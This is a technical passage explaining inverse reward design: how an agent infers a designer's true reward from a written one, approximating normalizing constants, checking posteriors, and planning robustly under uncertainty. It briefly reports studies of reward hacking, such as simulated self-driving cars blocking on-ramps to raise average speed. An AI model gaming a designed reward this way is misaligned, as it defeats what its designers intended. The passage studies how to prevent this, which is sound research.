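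The standard formula can fit this designer if we replace the ideal planner with the learner she actually used. A reward is then probable if it leads that learner to good behaviour within the available training time. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) generated about ten million random rewards for one task and found 5,000 that made the intended behaviour optimal. A model with an ideal planner would treat all 5,000 as equally likely choices, but the learner made faster progress with some than with others. If the designer has recorded which terms are there only to help learning, it is simpler to leave those terms out.

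### Scoring states or choosing by behaviour

The standard model works less well for designers who score states one at a time, as most participants did in the Hungry Thirsty study by Booth and colleagues. One of them wrote [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], the reward that keeps the agent at the water. Suppose a working reward would have given just 20 steps without hunger. At β = 1, the formula then makes that reward e²⁰ (nearly 500 million) times as probable as the one the participant wrote. An agent using this model would sooner believe that the participant wanted it to stay at the water than that the participant made a mistake.

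The numbers make more sense as a ranking of situations. Being hungry but not thirsty is better than being fed but thirsty, because the agent can go and eat. In reinforcement learning, a state's value is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. The participant seems to have written down something like values and used them as rewards, so the agent is rewarded repeatedly for good prospects that it never acts on.

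Scoring actions is less risky than scoring states. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) models a trainer's feedback as an "advantage", meaning how much better an action is than what the agent would usually do. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if a system uses such scores as rewards, but with each action compared to the best possible behaviour. The best action in any state then scores zero, and all worse actions score below zero. If the scores contain no errors, an agent still gets the highest total by acting optimally, and it gains nothing by lingering in a pleasant state.

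If a designer scores states, the model should compare the numbers she writes with how good she thinks each state is, and ignore the behaviour those numbers produce. This fits best if she never runs the agent. But the participants in Booth and colleagues' study did run theirs, and half of them pointed out a specific error before changing their reward. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, since some rewards worked in the easier layouts but not in the harder ones. We would expect this if people chose rewards by watching the agent in a few layouts, but also if they only scored states, because flawed rewards are more likely to fail when food and water are far apart.

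People may well care both about describing the rewards correctly and about what the listener will do. In an experiment with 99 participants, *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) found that people adapted their advice to how far ahead they had to think, as the model of Sumers and colleagues predicts. But they also regularly chose a true statement over one that would have earned the listener more.

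A more realistic model might therefore have the designer come up with candidate rewards by ranking states, then choose among them by watching the agent. The set of options would contain only the rewards she tried. Her final choice would show that she preferred its results to those of her other attempts, not that it was close to the best possible reward. Rob could use this model only if someone had kept the rewards she rejected.

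*Active Inverse Reward Design* illustrates what each part of such a model could contribute. Alice is writing a reward for an agent that buys flights. She first penalises only the price, at one point per dollar, and the agent picks a $6 flight with a stopover instead of the $7 nonstop flight she wants. She then adds a penalty of 5 points per stop, and the agent picks the nonstop flight. Her choice of the second version shows only that avoiding the stopover is worth more than a dollar to her, since any penalty above 1 point would have had the same effect. She would in fact pay $5 to avoid a stopover, so her penalty is exactly right, but a model based only on the agent's behaviour cannot use its size.

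## Computing which true rewards remain plausible

A designer model gives the probability that Alice would write a certain reward if Rob already knew what she wanted. Rob has to go the other way, from the reward she wrote to the probability of each true reward. Bayes' rule does this:

P(w | w̃, M) = P(w̃ | w, M) · P(w) / P(w̃ | M).

Here w is a candidate for the true weights, and P(w) is its prior probability. As before, w̃ is the written weights and M is the design environment. P(w̃ | M) is the probability of the written reward, averaged over all candidates.

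The designer model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues supplies P(w̃ | w, M). If φ̃ stands for the average features of the trajectories that w̃ leads to in M, it gives

P(w̃ | w, M) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(β w·φᵥ).

Z(w) is the normalising constant, a sum over every reward v that Alice could have written, and φᵥ stands for the average features of the behaviour that v would produce. (If the weights can take any value, an integral replaces the sum.) Putting this into Bayes' rule gives

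P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

The numerator measures how well the written reward would serve Alice if w were true, and Z(w) measures how well the alternatives would have served her. A candidate gains probability if the written reward scores well under it compared with the alternatives.

### Four candidates and two paths

Suppose the design environment has two paths to the target, one across four dirt cells and one across two grass cells. Rob knows each dirt cell is worth −1. The true weight of grass is either −1 or −3, and the true weight of lava is either 0 or −6, with all four combinations equally likely. Alice can write one reward that sends Rob along the dirt path or another that sends him along the grass path. She writes the first, and β is 1.

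Take the candidate with grass at −3 and lava at 0:

- The dirt path is worth 4 × (−1) = −4, and the grass path 2 × (−3) = −6.
- The exponentials are e⁻⁴ = 0.0183 and e⁻⁶ = 0.0025, so Z(w) = 0.0208.
- Alice would write the dirt-path reward with probability 0.0183 / 0.0208 = 0.88.
- Multiplying by the prior of 0.25 gives 0.22.

With grass at −1, the grass path is worth −2. Z(w) is then 0.0183 + 0.1353 = 0.154, and the probability of writing the dirt-path reward is only 0.12. The lava weight changes nothing in either case, because neither path crosses lava. The four products sum to 0.5, so Rob divides each of them by 0.5:

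| True grass | True lava | Chance of writing the dirt-path reward | Times the prior of 0.25 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| −3 | −6 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The probability that grass is worth −3 has risen from 0.5 to 0.44 + 0.44 = 0.88. The probability that lava is worth −6 is still 0.44 + 0.06 = 0.5.

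The posterior stays the same as the prior on whatever the design environment could not reveal. If Rob initially thought there was a 1% chance that lava is bad, he would still think so after seeing Alice's reward, and would be no more careful. Someone has to choose a sensible prior and include rewards that penalize lava among the candidates.

A prior can also link the two weights. Suppose Rob thinks that people who mind grass have an 80% chance of minding lava, while others have only a 20% chance. He again starts at 50% for both. After he reads the reward, his probability that lava is bad rises to 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.2, or about 73%. The reward gives him direct evidence only about grass, but his prior makes that indirect evidence about lava.

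### The constant that cancels and the one that doesn't

All of Rob's evidence in this example comes from the constant Z(w). The dirt path is worth −4 under every candidate, so the numerator is the same in all four rows. Without Z(w), he would have stayed at 50% on grass.

P(w̃ | M) is much easier to handle. It has the same value for every candidate, so Rob can leave it out until the end and then rescale, as he did by dividing by 0.5. The two constants are easy to confuse. One reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the difficult sum ran over true rewards, and raised the paper's score after the researchers explained that it runs over the rewards a designer could have written.

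*MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay, 2012) named this kind of problem "doubly intractable". When there are too many candidates to list, statisticians usually sample from the posterior with a long random walk, a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The walk is exact only after infinitely many steps, and when the constant depends on the candidate, each step also requires a sum that nobody can compute.

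With written rewards, Rob has to solve a planning problem for every term of that sum, since he needs to know how an agent would behave under each reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) studies a simulated car merging into another lane, whose reward has six weights. The planner produced 2.57 trajectories per second. If each weight could take ten values, there would be a million possible rewards, and planning for all of them would take four and a half days. Planning 500 trajectories at once raised the rate to about 158 per second, which would cut the time to under two hours. This works only if the simulator and the reward can be run on many cases in parallel.

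Rob can reuse plans, because what an agent does under a written reward doesn't depend on what Alice truly wants. He can plan once for each written reward and then score the resulting behaviour under every candidate true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* used stored trajectories from a pool of 100 written rewards to evaluate a million candidates. Many written rewards lead to the same behaviour, which limits what is lost by using a small pool. But when the researchers let a simulated designer write any of the candidate rewards, they had to cut the number of candidates to 10,000 to keep the exact calculation feasible.

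### Sampling the alternatives

One of the two approximations that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose replaces the full sum with a random sample of N rewards:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σ exp(β w·φᵢ), for i from 0 to N − 1.

Here φᵢ stands for the features of the behaviour that the i-th sampled reward produces. The extra term in front uses φ_w, the features Rob would produce if he pursued the candidate w itself. (Some printings of the paper leave out the exponential or the β in this term, but it needs both.)

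Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the extra term helped in practice. It probably helped because it adds the best result the candidate allows, which a small sample could miss. But it also requires Rob to plan again for every candidate. Jerry He and Anca Dragan found that this slowed their inference a great deal, so they instead used exp(β w·φ̃), with the features of the reward the designer had actually written, which Rob already has.

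We can compare these choices on the map with two paths. Suppose Rob samples just two alternatives, each equally likely to produce either path. The table shows his resulting probability that grass is worth −3, which should be 88%:

| Paths the two alternatives produce | No extra term | Extra term with φ_w | Extra term with φ̃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dirt | 50% | 76% | 50% |
| One of each | 88% | 88% | 81% |
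| Both grass | 98% | 95% | 93% |

If both alternatives lead to the dirt path, Rob never considers that Alice could have sent him over the grass. With φ_w, he does consider it, because the candidate with grass at −1 would choose the route over the grass. The shortcut from He and Dragan lacks this advantage, but it should do little harm with a large sample, where the extra term hardly matters.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* uses no extra term and averages the sampled terms instead of summing them. Averaging doesn't change the posterior, because it divides every candidate's constant by the same N.

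Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, examined the same problem for robots that learn from demonstrations and corrections. They compared a sample average with an approximation that keeps only the largest term of the sum. With ten samples, the average was more accurate when β was low, and the largest term was more accurate when β was high. A high β means the demonstrator almost always picks the best option, so that option's term dominates the constant. The finding supports including φ_w, which supplies the largest term if the agent plans well.

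### Treating the reward as imagined demonstrations

The other approximation of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaces Z(w) with the constant from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This is a form of IRL in which a demonstrator takes each trajectory with a probability proportional to the exponential of its true reward. The new constant adds up over trajectories ξ instead of rewards:

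Z(w) = (Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β.

The posterior can then be rearranged as

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · [exp(w·φ̃) / Σ exp(w·φ(ξ))]^β.

If the written reward leads to a single trajectory, the part in square brackets is the probability that a person with true weights w would demonstrate that trajectory. Raising it to the power β gives the probability of seeing the trajectory β times in a row, so Rob can treat β as the number of times Alice has demonstrated it and run ordinary IRL. If the reward leads to several trajectories, he uses their average features.

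This saves Rob from sampling alternative rewards. In a small grid, he can add up the exponentiated rewards of all trajectories in one pass through the map for each candidate. In the example, this method also gives 88%, because there is exactly one reward for each path.

The two methods give different posteriors when the numbers of rewards and paths differ. If nine of Alice's ten possible rewards led to the dirt path, the exact posterior for grass at −3 would fall to 64%, but the IRL version would stay at 88%, because it counts only the two paths.

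The exact method and the IRL approximation also differ when the designer is reliable. With β at 10, Alice would almost certainly write the dirt-path reward whether the true grass weight were −3 or −10, so the exact method gives practically no evidence for one weight over the other. The IRL version instead models ten demonstrations by someone slightly erratic. This person would take the dirt path all ten times with a probability of only 28% if the grass weight were −3, but almost certainly if it were −10. The approximation therefore favours −10 by about 3.6 to 1, although Alice has done nothing to show how strongly she dislikes grass.

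### Adding the same features to every path

Both approaches ignore anything that all trajectories share. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state in Proposition 1 of their paper that the posterior stays the same if we add the same list of numbers φ₀ to every trajectory's features in the design environment.

Adding φ₀ changes the score of every trajectory by the same amount, so the agent behaves as before under each written reward. The numerator exp(β w·φ̃) and every term of Z(w) are multiplied by exp(β w·φ₀), so this factor cancels. In the IRL version, each term inside the brackets is multiplied by exp(w·φ₀), and raising the sum to the power β turns this into the same factor.

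This is why we could leave out the reward for reaching the target, which both paths in the example reach. Having lava on the map also isn't enough to teach Rob about lava. Suppose both paths had to cross one cell of lava. If lava is worth −6, the dirt path is now worth −10 and the grass path −12 or −8, but the chances of Alice writing each reward are the same as before, so Rob stays at 50% on lava. He would learn about lava only if some behaviour Alice could have chosen crossed more of it than another.

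If Rob left out the constant Z(w), he would compare e⁻⁴ for harmless lava with e⁻¹⁰ for harmful lava, and conclude that lava is harmless by odds of about 400 to 1. Hoegerman and Losey give a similar example with a robot that learns how to hold a cup. A person who wants the cup horizontal demonstrates holding it that way. The correct reward gives this demonstration −5, while the reward for holding the cup vertically gives it about −1.6 because its scores are higher overall. A robot that ignores the constant therefore learns to hold the cup vertically. For linear rewards with weight vectors of equal length, Hoegerman and Losey prove that a robot can safely ignore the constant only if the possible feature counts form a sphere around zero, which will rarely be true in real tasks.

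### Drawing samples from the posterior

Rob can list four candidates, but he can't list every combination of six continuous weights. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* instead samples candidates with the Metropolis algorithm, a standard MCMC method. Rob proposes a candidate near his current one and calculates the ratio of its posterior probability to the current one's. If the ratio is at least 1, he moves to the new candidate. Otherwise, he moves with a probability equal to the ratio. In the long run, he spends time at each candidate in proportion to its posterior probability.

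In the example, a proposal to change the grass weight from −1 to −3 always succeeds, while the reverse succeeds with probability 0.12 / 0.88, or about 13.5%. Rob therefore eventually spends 88% of his time at −3. Proposals to change only the lava weight always succeed, so he spends half his time at each lava value. P(w̃ | M) cancels from these ratios, but Z(w) does not, so Rob still has to approximate it.

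Murray and colleagues found a way to cancel Z(w) as well, which they call the exchange algorithm. When Rob considers moving from w to w′, he also imagines a designer whose true weights are w′ and draws a reward v that she might write. If the prior is even and proposals are equally likely in both directions, he uses the ratio

exp(β w′·φ̃) / exp(β w·φ̃) × exp(β w·φᵥ) / exp(β w′·φᵥ).

Suppose he proposes to go from −3 to −1. An Alice who valued grass at −1 would write the dirt-path reward 12% of the time, in which case the ratio is 1 and he moves. The other 88% of the time she would write the grass-path reward, which makes the ratio e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. He therefore moves with probability 0.119 + 0.881 × 0.018, which is again 13.5%, without using Z(w) in the ratio.

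*A categorical account of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* (2026) explains that the exchange algorithm is meant for models that can generate synthetic data but whose normalizing constants can't be computed. Generating the synthetic data v from the designer model is trivial when there are only two possible rewards, but it is itself a hard sampling problem when there is a continuous range of them.

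Hoegerman and Losey therefore draw the imaginary observation with a second, shorter random walk. On their cup example, this took 20% longer than the simpler approximations for the same number of steps. They tested the method on 100 simulated people in each of three tasks, such as pushing a box or pouring coffee. It recovered the true weights more accurately than ignoring the constant, sampling it or using its largest term, both for noisy demonstrators (β = 5) and for consistent ones (β = 25). It also did best when ten real people corrected a robot arm by hand. The slowdown would probably be much greater than 20% for written rewards, because every step of the second walk would propose another reward and require another plan.

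A particle filter suits a designer who keeps revising the reward. He and Dragan represent the posterior with a set of sampled candidates, called particles. Each time a new reward arrives, they score every particle by the probability that a designer with that true reward would have written the new one, then draw a new set of particles in proportion to the scores. If Rob started with 25 particles for each of his four candidates, he would end up with about 44, 44, 6 and 6.

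Planning takes most of the time here too. To choose the next environment to show the designer, He and Dragan planned for 500 particles in each of 64 environments. These 32,000 plans took about four minutes on a cloud computer, but would have taken three and a half hours one at a time. If the designer adds a feature, the old particles have no weight for it, so He and Dragan use MCMC to recompute the posterior from all the rewards received so far.

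### Checking a computed posterior

We can't look up a real designer's true reward, so we can test Rob's computation by simulating designers whose true rewards we know. We draw a true reward from the prior, use the designer model to choose a written reward, and show Rob only the written reward. Out of 1,000 simulated Alices, about 500 have a true grass weight of −3, and 440 of these write the dirt-path reward. About 60 of the other 500 also write it. Among all those who write it, 88% have a true grass weight of −3, which matches Rob's posterior. If his program gave 95%, the computation would have to contain an error, since the simulation and the inference share all their assumptions.

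The next step is to give the simulated designers a different β from the one Rob assumes. If their β is 0.5, only 73% of those who write the dirt-path reward have grass at −3, so Rob's 88% confidence is too high. If their β is 2, 98% do, so his confidence is too low. *Active Inverse Reward Design* used 0.5 for both the simulated designers and the inference, so its main results don't test this mismatch. According to its appendix, a β that is too low makes inefficient use of the answers, and a high one can lead to overfitting.

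He and Dragan did use different values of β. Their inference assumed β = 1, while their simulated designers had 0.1 divided by the number of design environments. They then planned with the average of the posterior in 500 new environments and measured regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst rewards there. With well-chosen design environments, this did better than following the designed reward. That is encouraging, but the average can lead to good plans even if the spread around it is far too narrow, so the probabilities are worth checking too.

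A narrow posterior may also be inaccurate. *Active Inverse Reward Design* tested a case where the inference assumed a linear true reward but the real one was quadratic. The posterior became narrow, yet the agent still did badly in new environments.

Rob should also repeat the inference with new and larger samples of alternatives. With two alternatives and the φ_w term, his answer ranged from 76% to 95%. With twenty, a sample that splits twelve to eight gives 85% or 91%, depending on which path has the majority. If the answer keeps changing this much, the sample is too small. Changing the range he draws the alternatives from is a separate test. If most rewards in that range lead to the dirt path, a larger sample will only bring him closer to the answer for that range, which may not be the range Alice had in mind.

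Features missing from the design environment provide an easy check on the computation, because the probabilities of their possible rewards should match the prior. With 500 independent samples, the share with lava at −6 should usually be within about four percentage points of 50%. Particle filters need particular care because each random redraw of the particles changes this share slightly. With 100 particles and ten revisions of the reward, the share will typically drift by about 15 percentage points, even if Alice has never seen a map with lava.

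## Judging where the designed reward can be trusted

On a new map, Rob can use his posterior to work out where Alice's reward is still evidence of what she wants. This takes three steps:

1. List the features that never varied in the design environments.
2. Find features that always moved together there but come apart on the new map.
3. Measure how much the plausible rewards disagree about each cell or plan, leaving out differences that can't affect behaviour.

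### Features that never varied or never came apart

A feature varied only if some of Rob's available plans collected more of it than others, so lava that every route had to cross still goes on the list of features that didn't vary. Rob can then ignore any listed feature that is the same for all his plans on the new map.

Features that always varied together are harder to notice than features that never varied. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a version of Rob's world with two sensors that each classify terrain as grass, dirt or target, so the reward has six features, three per sensor. The sensors always agree in the design environment, but on the new map sensor 1 classifies lava as grass and sensor 2 classifies it as the target.

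Suppose a target cell is worth 1 and a grass cell −0.2, which are values from another of their tests. Alice could put these weights on either sensor or split them equally:

| Where the weights are | Both sensors read "target" | Both read "grass" | Sensor 1 reads "grass", sensor 2 "target" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Sensor 2 | 1 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Half on each | 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

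The three rewards produce the same behaviour in the design environment, so Alice's choice among them gives no evidence about the new cell's value. That value could lie outside this range, because the design environment only requires the two target weights to add up to 1 and the two grass weights to add up to −0.2. If the target weights were 100.8 on sensor 1 and −99.8 on sensor 2, with the whole grass weight on sensor 1, the new cell would be worth −100. Rob needs his prior to judge how likely such weights are.

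A single calculation covers both steps. For each pair of plans in the design environments, Rob lists the feature differences d. He then looks for changes u to the weights that leave every comparison between these plans the same, meaning u·d = 0 for every pair. Raising the lava weight is one such change, and moving target weight from one sensor to the other is another. If any of these changes gives a nonzero u·d for two plans on the new map, the design environments do not determine the difference between those plans' scores. The calculation also finds groups of three or more features that always moved together, which Rob would miss if he checked features in pairs.

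### How much the plausible rewards disagree

Two rewards can contain different numbers and still lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) prove that this happens if we multiply a reward by a positive number or add the same number to every state's reward. They remove these differences by subtracting the lowest state reward from each one and dividing by the gap between the highest and the lowest, so state rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Two rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment exactly when their rescaled versions match.

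Rob has to be careful with both operations. The agents in this proof never stop acting, so every plan collects the added number equally often. But if a drive ends at the target, longer routes collect the number more often. On the first map in this reference, the shortcut over six cells scored 0 and the detour over seven scored 3. Subtracting 4 points per cell changes the scores to −24 and −25, so Rob would now take the shortcut.

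Rescaling over all terrain types can also hide the disagreement Rob is looking for. Suppose two candidates both assign 1 to the target and −0.2 to grass, but the first assigns 0 to lava and the second −100. After each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, grass is at 0 for the first candidate and 0.99 for the second, while lava is at 0.17 and 0. The candidates now seem to disagree about grass and almost agree about lava. Fixing the scale on familiar terrain is better. With grass at 0 and the target at 1, lava is at 0.17 for the first candidate and −83 for the second.

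Disagreement about a cell matters only if it affects the choice between plans. Suppose Rob can stop at the cell where his two sensors give different readings, or travel on to one that both read as the target, with an extra penalty of 0.3. Stopping is better than travelling on by 0.3 if the weights are on sensor 2, but worse by 0.9 if they are on sensor 1 and by 0.3 if they are split. Without the extra penalty, stopping would not be better under any of these three rewards, so Rob could travel on without knowing which was right.

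The third step can also clear plans that the first two flagged. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give an example with four flights: $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Suppose Alice tested her flight-booking agent with only the cheapest and the fastest, and was right to be happy when it took the cheapest. The fastest costs $8 more and saves eight hours, so an hour must be worth less than $1 to her. That rules out the $6 flight, which costs $4 more than the $2 flight and saves only three hours. But the $2 flight is better than the $1 flight if an hour is worth more than 25 cents to her, and her test doesn't show whether it is.

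### Differences that behaviour cannot reveal

Many rewards can make the same observed behaviour optimal, and observing more of that behaviour won't tell them apart. Ng and Russell described this problem, which researchers call partial identifiability, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The problem also affects written rewards, because inverse reward design judges a reward by the behaviour it produces.

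Ng and Russell found a condition that describes all the compatible rewards. If R is the list of state rewards and π the observed policy, then π is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The matrices P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy π and under action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under π, so the condition requires the policy to lead to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition, since a person indifferent to every outcome could behave in any way.

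Earlier methods picked one reward from this set by a rule of thumb. According to *Offline Inverse RL*, recent work instead computes the whole set of compatible rewards and postpones the choice. Rob needs the whole set too, because he can't see where rewards disagree if he has only one.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward leave various kinds of evidence the same, even with unlimited data. One of these changes is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward for each step. The additions cancel along the way, so an agent that acts forever loses Φ of its starting state whatever it does. Other changes can matter a great deal in a new environment:

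| Change to the reward | Optimal behaviour in the design environment | Optimal behaviour in a new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply it by a positive number | Same | Same |
| Apply potential shaping | Same | Same, if the discount factor is the same |
| Move reward between the possible outcomes of an action, keeping the average | Same | Can differ if the odds change |
| Make a state worse that the agent could reach but avoids | Same | Can differ if the alternatives change |
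| Change the reward of a state the agent cannot reach | Same | Can differ if the agent can reach it |

Skalse and colleagues prove a surprising consequence of the third row. If the odds of an action's outcomes differ between two environments, then for any target value, some reward that fits the old environment perfectly gives the action that value in the new one. For example, suppose an action leads to place A or place B with equal odds and is worth 0 on average. The outcomes could be worth 0 each, or −125 for A and 125 for B. If A's probability rises to 90%, the action is still worth 0 in the first case but −100 in the second.

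This would be a serious problem for Rob, but it applies to rewards that can depend on where each action happens to lead. Skalse and colleagues note that this kind of change is not possible if the reward depends only on the current state, or only on the state and action. Alice's reward is of this simpler type, so a slippery new map doesn't by itself make her grass weight meaningless.

More varied design environments narrow the set of compatible rewards. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents that choose actions partly at random but favour better ones. In a world with 16 states and four actions, a reward that depends on both state and action consists of 64 numbers. The four action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the agent's policy provides only 48 independent numbers and leaves 16 free. But Cao and colleagues prove that observing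 the same agent in a second, sufficiently different environment fixes the reward up to an added constant.

The result assumes that the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every state, including how often it makes each mistake. Rob would still learn nothing about lava from two lava-free maps.

### Trusting the reward near familiar behaviour

Rob can also judge trust by how far a plan departs from familiar behaviour. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. They assume that the designed reward and the true reward have a positive correlation r across the states and actions this policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the designed reward earns less true reward than the reference policy.

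They prove a lower bound on the true reward of a new policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [designed gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Each gain is the new policy's average reward minus the reference policy's, divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy. χ² measures how differently the two policies spend their time. It is the sum of (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀ over all state-action pairs, where μ₀ is the share of time the reference policy spends on a pair and μ is the new policy's share.

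Suppose r = 0.8 and the reference policy spends 90% of its time on roads and 10% on tracks. A new policy spends half its time on each but otherwise behaves the same way. Then χ² = 0.4²/0.9 + 0.4²/0.1 = 1.78, and the square root in the bound comes to 0.8. If the designed reward has risen by 1.2 standard deviations, the true reward must have risen by at least (1.2 − 0.8)/0.8 = 0.5. If the reference policy had spent only 1% of its time on tracks, the same shift of 40 percentage points would raise the square root from 0.8 to 2.4. The bound doesn't apply to policies that do something the reference policy never does.

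Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that maximises the designed reward minus a penalty for leaving familiar states and actions. They tested it in five environments where the designed reward has a known flaw. In the traffic simulator, for example, the designed reward is average speed, while the true reward depends on commuting time. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars block the on-ramps so that traffic on the motorway can move freely. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better:

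| Environment | Reference policy | Designed reward alone | Designed reward with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Language model responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

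The penalty prevented reward hacking in all five environments. In traffic control and insulin dosing, it also achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward brought, but in the pandemic simulator it achieved only 11%. These results use the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by measuring the true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess both the strength and r.

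The penalty has to compare the situations the policies reach, not just the actions they take in each one. With insulin, giving slightly less at every step looks like a small change in actions but takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a broad class based only on actions can guarantee an improvement.

The bound can also be too cautious. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks in which some familiar-looking policy improves both rewards, but the bound never guarantees a gain. The bound also compares two policies in the same environment, so if even ordinary driving on a new map leads through unfamiliar terrain, someone has to establish again that the two rewards are correlated there.

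### Hazards that look familiar

Suppose the new map has icy paths and Rob's perception system labels them as dirt. Ice then has the same features as dirt, so every candidate reward gives them the same score. None of the features on the unvaried list appears, and no features that used to occur together now occur separately. If Rob's description of each state consists of these labels, the reference policy also seems to have visited ice many times. A second sensor helps only if its readings for ice and dirt differ.

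Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem when they based Rob's reward on the output of a terrain classifier. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, and Rob avoided lava much less reliably than when the reward used raw sensor readings. Raw readings can also fail if the candidate rewards are too simple. They point out that if Rob saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wants. The candidates might then all be wrong even if they agreed with each other.

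The feature checks can also miss a change in layout. In the Hungry Thirsty study by Booth and colleagues, the same combinations of hunger and thirst occurred in every layout, but many rewards that worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners failed when they were in opposite corners. Rob could catch such a failure by comparing whole plans with food and water at the new distance, if his candidates include rewards that rank those plans differently.

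False alarms are also common, since a harmless flower bed is as new to Rob as lava. The checks show only that Alice's reward is no evidence about the flowers. To detect ice, he needs a check that works on the raw camera image, where a frozen path may still look different from a dry one. Neural networks that learn rewards from images need their own uncertainty estimates for such a check.

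## Planning when several rewards remain possible

Suppose Rob can take two routes to the target on a new map. The first crosses six dirt cells, and the second crosses two dirt cells and one lava cell. Rob knows that dirt is worth −1, but he still thinks lava is equally likely to be worth 0 or −6. The first route scores −6 either way. The second scores −2 if lava is worth 0 and −8 if it is worth −6.

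The literal agent, which gives lava a weight of 0, takes the lava route. So does an agent that uses the whole posterior and maximises its expected reward, because the lava route is worth 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−8) = −5 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this amounts to planning with a single reward, the mean of the candidates. For linear rewards,

E[w·φ] = E[w]·φ.

The mean lava weight is −3, so an agent certain of −3 would also score the lava route at −5. An agent that gave equal probability to −100 and 94 would make the same choice, because their mean is also −3.

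The uncertainty does matter if Rob can find out what lava is worth before he chooses. He would then take the lava route half the time and the dirt route otherwise, for an average of −4. If he can't find out, he needs a rule that takes into account how much the candidate rewards differ. The simplest is to judge each route by its worst score, which is −8 for the lava route and −6 for the dirt route, so Rob stays on the dirt.

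### Worst cases and bad averages

Rob can look for the worst case in two ways. He can find the candidate reward that is worst for a whole trajectory ξ, and choose the trajectory with the highest value of

min w·φ(ξ).

Or he can find the worst candidate separately for each state s along the way, and choose the trajectory with the highest value of

Σ min w·φ(s).

Suppose Rob knows that either red ground or black ground is worth −6 and the other is worth 0. A route over one cell of each must score −6. The stepwise rule assigns −6 to both cells, for a total of −12, which Rob knows is impossible. If the alternative were a detour over nine dirt cells, he would take it under the stepwise rule but not under the other rule.

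Even so, the stepwise rule was substantially more robust when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two. They suspect this is because Rob has only a sample of candidates. Suppose a map has five unfamiliar terrains, each equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and Rob draws ten candidates. Only one candidate in 32 makes all five terrains harmful, so his sample has about a 27% chance of including one, but there is an over 99% chance that all five terrains are each harmful in at least one of the ten. The stepwise rule is also easier to plan with, since Rob can give every cell its lowest value and then plan as usual.

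Both rules depend on how many candidates Rob draws. One with a probability of 1% turns up in 10% of samples of ten but in 63% of samples of a hundred. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this problem by averaging over a fixed share of the worst outcomes. At a level of α = 0.95, it is the average score over the worst 5% of the posterior. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a formula that also works for a finite list of candidates:

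CVaR = max over σ of { σ − E[max(σ − X, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

Here X is a plan's score under a candidate drawn from the posterior, and the best σ is roughly the score at the edge of the worst 5%. That score is an older measure called value at risk, which ignores how bad the scores below it are. The table gives the lava route's score under four rules and three beliefs. The dirt route always scores −6.

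| Rob's belief about lava | Expected reward | Worst case | Value at risk | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of −6, otherwise 0 | −5 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| 1% chance of −6, otherwise 0 | −2.06 | −8 | −2 | −3.2 |
| 1% chance of −100, otherwise 0 | −3 | −102 | −2 | −22 |

In the middle row, the worst 5% consists of a 1% chance of −8 and a 4% chance of −2, which average −3.2. A planner using CVaR crosses the lava only in that case, where harm is both unlikely and mild. The worst-case planner never crosses, and the expected-reward planner always does.

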